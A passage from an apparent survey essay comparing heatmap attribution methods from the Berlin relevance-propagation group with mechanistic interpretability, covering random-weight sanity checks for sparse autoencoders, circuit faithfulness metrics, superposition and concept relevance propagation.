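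*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) added another quality measure to the Quantus toolkit. But the tests can disagree. Binder and colleagues found that pixel-flipping and the randomisation tests ranked methods in nearly opposite orders. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) therefore deals with how to tell which tests are reliable.

Quantus was built to evaluate heatmaps, so a safety researcher could not have used it directly to evaluate a circuit or a sparse autoencoder. The list of questions would have been easier to reuse than the software.

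### Readable features from random weights

The clearest case of an old test exposing a problem with a new method involves sparse autoencoders. These produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have a language model label each one. They then check whether a language model can use the label to predict where the feature is active. Many took accurate predictions as a sign that the autoencoder had found something the network had learned.

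Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol checked this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge whether marked words activated the feature.

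For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models, where the random versions did relatively badly.

This is probably because text already has a lot of structure. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to label, and a random network can have such a feature because it receives the word as input. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, but the labelling scores did not reflect this difference.

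This is largely the same problem as with guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps showed the outlines in a photograph whatever the network had learned. In both cases, people mistook structure in the input for something the network had learned. But guided backpropagation gave almost the same explanation after randomisation, whereas the autoencoders found different features and only their average score stayed the same. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against autoencoders, as Heap and colleagues point out.

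Heap and colleagues also cite the 2018 randomisation tests as the model for their own. Mechanistic researchers already knew of the idea. Heap and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders had compared a trained transformer with a random one, and that the labelling scores separated them well, though both transformers had only one layer. Anthropic therefore did not need the heatmap literature to learn of the test, but reading it might have encouraged researchers to repeat the test whenever they moved to a larger model.

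In a February 2026 follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the best recovered 43 percent.

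The researchers then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as normal ones on labelling (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a causal test, in which researchers edit features to change one of the model's answers without changing another. For example, they might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while keeping its answer about the language spoken there.

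These figures make the features look more random than they were. In the most successful version, each feature's direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the directions were held fixed, the causal score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal training. The share of variation explained also fell, from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder. Training evidently helps, but a score of 0.6 on this test doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

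Korznikov and colleagues borrowed the phrase "sanity checks", which the 2018 paper made famous, but they cite Heap and colleagues and not that paper. By 2026, therefore, a researcher could learn this lesson from the mechanistic literature alone.

### One circuit with many scores

Mechanistic researchers test circuits in much the same way as pixel-flipping tests heatmaps. They replace the activations outside the circuit, an operation called ablation, and check whether the circuit can still do the task. In the two-input network, suppose someone proposes that h2 alone is the circuit for the input (2, 1). The full network outputs 5, and h2 contributes 2. The circuit's score depends on what replaces h1:

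| Replacement for h1 | Output | Share of the full output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 40% |
| 2, its value for the input (1, 1) | 4 | 80% |
| 4, its value for the input (2, 2) | 6 | 120% |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same effect in real circuits. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same method. Researchers had replaced either whole components or single connections between them, at every word or only at some. The replacements were zeros, noise, averages or values from another prompt.

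Their main case was GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John), the best-known circuit in a language model. The score is the circuit's preference for the right name as a percentage of the full model's preference. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87 percent. Other reasonable choices gave scores above 100 percent, meaning a stronger preference for the right name than the full model's, or below zero, meaning a preference for the wrong name.

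Even the method of averaging affected the score. If the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, dividing the circuit's average preference by the model's gives 80 percent, but averaging the two prompts' percentages (50 and 200) gives 125 percent. The second method also gave much higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, so the average could look good even when the circuit matched the model very poorly on individual prompts.

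Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from written programs, where the correct circuit is known. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each character. Replacing its activation with zero destroys this information, so the connection seems essential. But replacing it with the activation from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same, and the connection then seems unnecessary. An earlier study had tested algorithms that search for circuits by swapping in activations from another text, but it graded them against the circuit found by zeroing activations and concluded that they missed parts of it. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement method for the search and the grading, all three algorithms found the circuit perfectly.

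This is only partly the problem that Hooker and colleagues had raised. Unnatural activations can distort a circuit's score, just as unnatural pictures can distort a heatmap's, but the choice of replacement can also change what the test measures. Replacing activations with zeros tests whether the circuit can predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only whether the circuit can identify the right one. Either test is valid as long as researchers say which they are using.

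Miller and colleagues cite neither Samek nor Hooker, but mechanistic researchers already understood the danger of unnatural data. For this reason, several of the studies that Miller and colleagues review avoided zeros and noise and used averages or values from real prompts. Mechanistic researchers could have learned earlier from the heatmap literature to report results for several replacements. They could not have learned which replacement to use, because heatmap researchers had not settled that question either. *Back to the Baseline* (December 2025) was still examining how replacement values affect the scores of heatmaps.

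### A dead salmon in the scanner

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, 100 tests of pure noise produce about five positive results.

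*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT language model with random weights and found several patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance.

They acknowledge that the correlations are an easy case, because the standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. A harder case is an effect that is well above chance but also appears in a random network. They propose running the same analysis on random networks and counting how often these match the original result. If none of 20 random networks matches it, the chance of a false alarm is below 5 percent (1 in 21). Unlike Hooker and colleagues' test, this doesn't require retraining the language model for methods applied after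 training.

Unlike the earlier criticism, *The Dead Salmons* emphasizes explanations that fit equally well but contradict each other. Suppose a network has two separate routes to the right answer, either of which is enough. Each route passes as a complete circuit, and removing just one doesn't change the answer. More data or a better correction will not reveal which is the real explanation, because the network uses both. Researchers have to ask a different question, such as what happens when both routes fail.

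Heatmap researchers had encountered a simpler form of this problem. Hooker and colleagues warned that if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. They suggested removing different amounts of the input and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. A mechanistic researcher who had read this might have thought to remove components in groups, but would not have found a general theory of when a circuit is the only possible explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for such a theory because neither field has one.

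The paper gives the older work full credit. It cites the 2018 randomisation tests and Kindermans and colleagues' critique of heatmaps alongside similar findings about probes, autoencoders and circuits.

### Faults that safety researchers found themselves

Mechanistic researchers can reply that activation patching was already a stricter test than most heatmap papers used. According to Hooker and colleagues, researchers often compared heatmaps by asking people whether they looked meaningful. Patching measures a component's effect directly, usually by swapping in an activation from a real prompt, and researchers can check faster estimates of that effect against it.

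Patching is a strong test of claims about which components matter, although it has its own version of the unnatural-data problem. Each activation may be normal, but the mixture of activations from two prompts may never occur in ordinary use. Patching also did not prevent the mistake with sparse autoencoders, because researchers scored the labels without any intervention.

Mechanistic researchers also found many of the faults themselves. *The Dead Salmons* cites a 2023 paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda showing that patching part of a layer's activations can switch on a route the network does not normally use. Another 2023 paper, by McGrath and colleagues, describes how other components can compensate when researchers remove one, which makes an important component look useless. Miller and colleagues published their study only a year or two after the GPT-2 circuit. Heatmap researchers took about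 two years to get from pixel-flipping to the objection about unnatural pictures, so mechanistic researchers were not unusually slow.

Familiarity with heatmaps did not guarantee careful testing either. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, about 71 percent of whom had used attribution methods. Almost a quarter either had not tested whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. The team also used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, covering heatmaps, autoencoders and circuits. Only 56 percent of the papers claimed to test faithfulness. The classification is approximate, since the model agreed with a human reader in 88 percent of 25 spot checks, but it suggests that many researchers ignored tests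 developed in their own field.

The charge of repeating old mistakes is therefore strongest for sparse autoencoders, where a known test that was fairly easy to run would have exposed the weakness of the labelling scores sooner. It is weaker for circuits, because the older field had warned of the problem but had no solution. The lessons have since begun to reach the newer field through people as well as papers. For example, Sara Hooker co-authored the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which proposes a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims.

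## Causal tests and learned features in the Berlin group's work

The separation may also have held back the Berlin group. By 2023 mechanistic researchers were changing activations inside networks to test their explanations, extracting features with sparse autoencoders, and studying language models that generate text. The Berlin group eventually did all three, but it started some much later than others.

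| | Mechanistic or language researchers | Berlin group |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off internal components | By 2020 | By 2021 |
| Activation patching | 2020 | 2025 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | 2025 |
| Generative language models | 2021 | 2024 |

The group began switching off network components almost as early as other researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many early studies of single neurons in language models used interventions to check their findings. In 2021 Lapuschkin, Müller, Samek and others published a method that uses relevance scores to decide which parts of a network to delete. The group had also started early on text, but Arras and colleagues explained networks that sort documents by topic rather than networks that generate text. The group seems not to have used activation patching until Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it to check their relevance scores.

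The lack of sparse autoencoders probably mattered most. Relevance propagation scores whatever units a researcher chooses, and the Berlin group usually chose neurons. If a neuron has several unrelated meanings, even an accurate score can't show which of them contributed to the output.

### Three features in two neurons

Elhage and others studied superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by training very small networks. They think of a feature as a direction in the space of activations. With two neurons this space is a plane, and three features can point in directions 120 degrees apart:

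A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The numbers are the activations of neurons 1 and 2, which can be negative in this example. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adds the products and sets the sum to zero if it is negative.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
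| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The next layer recovers any single feature perfectly, but it recovers two features at once at only half strength, and all three together cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at a time. In the experiments, small networks switched to superposition abruptly, but Elhage and the others thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

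Suppose that a network recognises a class by adding the recovered values of B and C, so either feature is enough. When only B is present, the output is 1, and the basic relevance rule gives 0.25 to neuron 1 and 0.75 to neuron 2. When only C is present, the output and both relevance scores are the same. The scores add up correctly in both cases, but they don't show which feature produced the output. Scoring features instead of neurons would give all the relevance to B in the first case and to C in the second.

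The sign of neuron 2's activation would show the difference in this small example, but no single activation would be enough in a real layer, which may have hundreds of neurons and many more features.

A neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such neurons also arise when features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. In a layer of two neurons, for example, two features on the diagonals would each activate both neurons, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate them. If the layer had three features, no rotation could give each its own axis, which is why sparse autoencoders use a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons.

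### Restricting relevance to chosen channels

The Berlin group's main method for explaining hidden layers dates from June 2022, before anyone had used sparse autoencoders on language models. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* to address a weakness of heatmaps, which show where the evidence is but not what the network recognised there. For example, heatmaps for a network that estimates people's ages may highlight the eyes of a child, a young adult and an older person alike, though the network may have responded to large irises in one picture and wrinkles in another.

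Concept relevance propagation runs the usual backward pass with one change. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of selected neurons and sets the rest to zero:

R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij / Σ_i′ a_i′ w_i′j ) m_j R_j

Here m_j is 1 for a selected neuron and 0 for any other. In the two-input network from the background section, selecting h1 gives relevances of 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. Selecting h2 gives 4 and −2. Adding the two sets gives the ordinary scores of 6 and −1, so the method splits the ordinary heatmap into parts.

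In an image classifier, researchers normally select channels. A channel is the set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image. Achtibat and colleagues assumed, "for simplicity", that each channel stands for exactly one concept.

Achtibat and colleagues also needed to find out what concept a channel represented. They chose the pictures in which the channel received the most relevance, and cropped them to the relevant part. Researchers commonly look at the pictures that activate a channel most strongly, but a channel can be highly active without affecting the answer. For a bird called the Northern Flicker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head. The new method showed that the dotted texture of the body was the most relevant feature, followed by concepts such as a red spot and black eyes.

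Repeating the procedure in lower layers produces a graph that resembles a circuit diagram for a single picture. In one example, the relevance of a channel for "animal on branch" came from channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. The graph shows which simpler features contributed to a more complex one, but the researchers did not work out from the weights how the network combines them.

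### Switching channels off

Achtibat and colleagues tested their relevance scores by changing the network. They took 250 pictures that VGG-16 had classified confidently and looked at a late layer with 512 channels. On average, 100 channels accounted for 95 percent of the positive relevance. When they set channels to zero one after another, starting with the most relevant, the output fell by 95 percent after 20. When they started with the least relevant, they could remove nearly all the channels before the output collapsed, partly because some of the least relevant channels had been evidence against the answer.

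This test applies pixel-flipping inside a network. It is causal, but narrower than activation patching with real values. Setting many channels to zero may put the network in an unusual state, and the test shows only whether the channels matter, not whether the researchers have correctly named the concepts they represent.

Another experiment was closer to a mechanistic investigation. The heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a watermark, and concept relevance propagation found the channels that responded to it. Switching off the 20 most relevant ones lowered the network's confidence but did not stop it from recognising the safe. The researchers then searched for other pictures in which one of these channels was relevant and found similar watermarks in several other classes, including whistles, mops and can openers. But the network also used the channel for a puma's whiskers and for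 spider webs, so deleting it to fix the watermark problem could have damaged correct answers.

### What 125 people could see

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people. They trained one network to rely on a black border around some pictures and another to make little use of it. Cropping out the border lowered the first network's output by 31.2 percent on average and the second's by 0.3 percent. The researchers recruited 125 people online, 25 for each explanation method, and showed each person 14 explanations. Participants judged whether the border had influenced the prediction, and guessing would be correct half the time.

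| Method | Correct answers | Self-reported clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 70.7% |
| Relevance propagation | 56.6% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| Concept relevance propagation | 80.9% | 64.1% |

The Berlin group's original method did little better than guessing, although people found its heatmaps the clearest. This supports the sceptics who said a plausible heatmap may not help anyone understand a network. The new method did far better, but people found it the least clear.

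The comparison does not show why the concept-based explanations did better. Participants who received them saw four concepts, each with its own heatmap, example pictures and a short written label. Some of the advantage may have come from the labels, which software suggested and the researchers improved where necessary. All participants also knew to look for the border, so the study doesn't show that they would have discovered an unknown fault.

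### Channels with more than one meaning

Masking can keep or remove a whole channel, but it can't separate features that share one. In the example with three features, selecting neuron 2 would keep 0.75 of the relevance whether the input contained B or C. The most relevant example pictures would mix B and C, and the quarter of each feature that passes through neuron 1 would be missing.

Achtibat and colleagues met such difficulties in practice. For a picture of a koala, several of the most relevant channels pointed to the face, but their example pictures didn't make clear what they detected. The researchers listed "poly-semantic" concepts as one possible reason why people find some explanations hard to understand. They also acknowledged that networks generally encode concepts in sets of filters, and grouped channels that were active on the same pictures. Grouping did not solve the problem,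 since of four channels that all responded to buttons, two counted in favour of a remote control and against a laptop, while another did the opposite.

In April 2024 the group tried to split neurons directly. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assumed that a neuron with two meanings receives its input through two different circuits. Their method works as follows:

1. Find the 100 pictures that activate the neuron most strongly.
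2. For each picture, score how much every neuron in the layer below contributed.
3. Group pictures with similar scores, and treat each group as a separate "virtual" neuron.

Dreyer and colleagues' method split one neuron in a ResNet image classifier into hairy dogs and mazes, and another into lipstick and boars. To check the results more widely, they used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures in each group were. Their method separated meanings better than an earlier one that grouped pictures by activations. Activations reflect everything in a picture, including a boat unrelated to the neuron, whereas contribution scores reflect what the neuron used.

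PURE is the best experimental evidence that treating each neuron as one concept had weakened the group's explanations, because splitting neurons produced measurably purer features. It also shows that attribution can help find features as well as score them. But PURE splits one neuron at a time, so it may miss a feature spread thinly over many neurons. Similarity measured with CLIP is also only a substitute for human judgement of whether the new features make sense.

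### Sparse autoencoders reach Berlin

The Berlin group's first sparse-autoencoder papers seem to date from spring 2025. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (April 2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues improved CLIP's results on three tasks, including resistance to misleading text in pictures, by suppressing selected features. Researchers at Mila in Montreal led the study, and two co-authors, Hufe and Samek, were at Fraunhofer HHI.

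A month later the group published its own combination of learned features and attribution. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 30,000 components on CLIP's final representation of a picture. To estimate how much each component contributed to a match between a picture and a text, they multiplied its activation by the gradient, an approach they adapted from attribution patching. When they switched components off in order of these scores, the output fell faster than with any other ranking they tried.

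The components covered 5,363 distinct concept labels, compared with fewer than 500 for principal component analysis, a standard technique that rotates the axes of the data. This comparison favours the autoencoder, which had many more components to label. Most of its components were hard to interpret, although those with high activations tended to be clearer. The method still revealed more than 220 cases in which CLIP relied on something unexpected. For example, CLIP could confuse the crane, a bird, with the machine of the same name.

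The strongest result came from a melanoma classifier built on a medical version of CLIP. Two of its most influential components responded to a red or pink background, which the classifier treated as evidence against cancer. When Dreyer and colleagues added red to the test pictures, the share of melanomas it recognised fell from 80.5 to 59.9 percent. After they retrained the classifier with randomly varied amounts of red in the pictures, the same colour change reduced that share by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

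This experiment shows that learned features and attribution together can find a medically important fault and help to reduce it. The group might have found the fault without an autoencoder, since Achtibat and colleagues had already used single channels to find medically irrelevant concepts in a different skin classifier. The more certain benefit was being able to study another kind of model, because the older methods did not apply directly to CLIP's transformer. The study used plain gradients, so it did not need the Berlin group's special relevance rules.

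The group was moving towards language models at about the same time. In June 2025, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues used relevance propagation to decide which parts of large language models to remove, in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*. As the title indicates, they were now studying the same kind of models as mechanistic researchers and, like them, searching for circuits.

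### Work with its own roots and users

The group's interest in hidden neurons came partly from its own work before the Circuits thread, not only from the mechanistic community. Achtibat and colleagues trace the use of internal attributions to the Berlin group's 2017 paper on deep Taylor decomposition, the mathematical justification for relevance propagation. They credit a 2018 review by Montavon, Samek and Müller with the idea of filtering relevance through selected neurons.

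By the time their paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, Achtibat and colleagues were also citing the Circuits thread and Olah's 2018 article in *Distill*. They cited the thread as evidence that neurons encode concepts people can understand, but its opening essay had also warned that some neurons have several meanings. The paper's supplement shows that the group knew of this problem, which was the main objection to its simplifying assumption. Better contact with mechanistic researchers might still have made the problem seem more urgent.

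Researchers had meanwhile applied the method beyond photographs. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) already lists its use on text, faces and recordings of brain activity. Achtibat and colleagues applied their version to a network trained to classify heartbeats in recordings from 47 people. They found a channel that responded to a high peak followed by a trough, a pattern that doctors associate with a certain kind of extra heartbeat. The channel accounted for only 4.4 percent of the relevance, but a doctor could compare the pattern with medical knowledge.

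Such work gave the group problems in which experts already knew some of the right answers, which studies of small language models could not offer. Its practical benefit is less certain, because Achtibat and colleagues did not test whether doctors made better diagnoses with these explanations.

### How much an earlier combination might have changed

The experiments show that single neurons were often poor units for explanation and that learned features let researchers study models the older tools could not handle well. It is conjecture that closer contact would have led to important discoveries years earlier. Researchers did not apply sparse autoencoders to language models until 2023, so the Berlin group could have gained about two years by adopting them immediately. It might also have spent part of that time on features that look meaningful but reveal little about the network, a problem that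 tests on random networks later exposed.

The loss from coming late to generative language models is harder to estimate. Someone could have applied the 2022 transformer rules to hidden components straight away, but nobody knows whether this would have revealed new circuits.

Part of the group also kept working with neurons in image classifiers after the new tools arrived. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) developed a way to assign relevance to any set of neurons across several layers. They divide the output among complete paths through the network, then add up the shares of the paths that pass through the chosen neurons. In the two-input network, the path from x1 through h2 carries 4 of the output's 5 units, or 0.8, and the path from x2 through h2 carries −0.4, so the relevance of h2 is 0.4.

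Xiong and colleagues present this as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It can reveal combinations of neurons that separate scores for each layer would miss, and its scores are comparable across layers. But the researchers demonstrated it on VGG-16, and its basic units are still neurons. In the example with three features, it would give neurons 1 and 2 the same scores for B as for C, unless the analysis also included the next-layer units that recover the two features.
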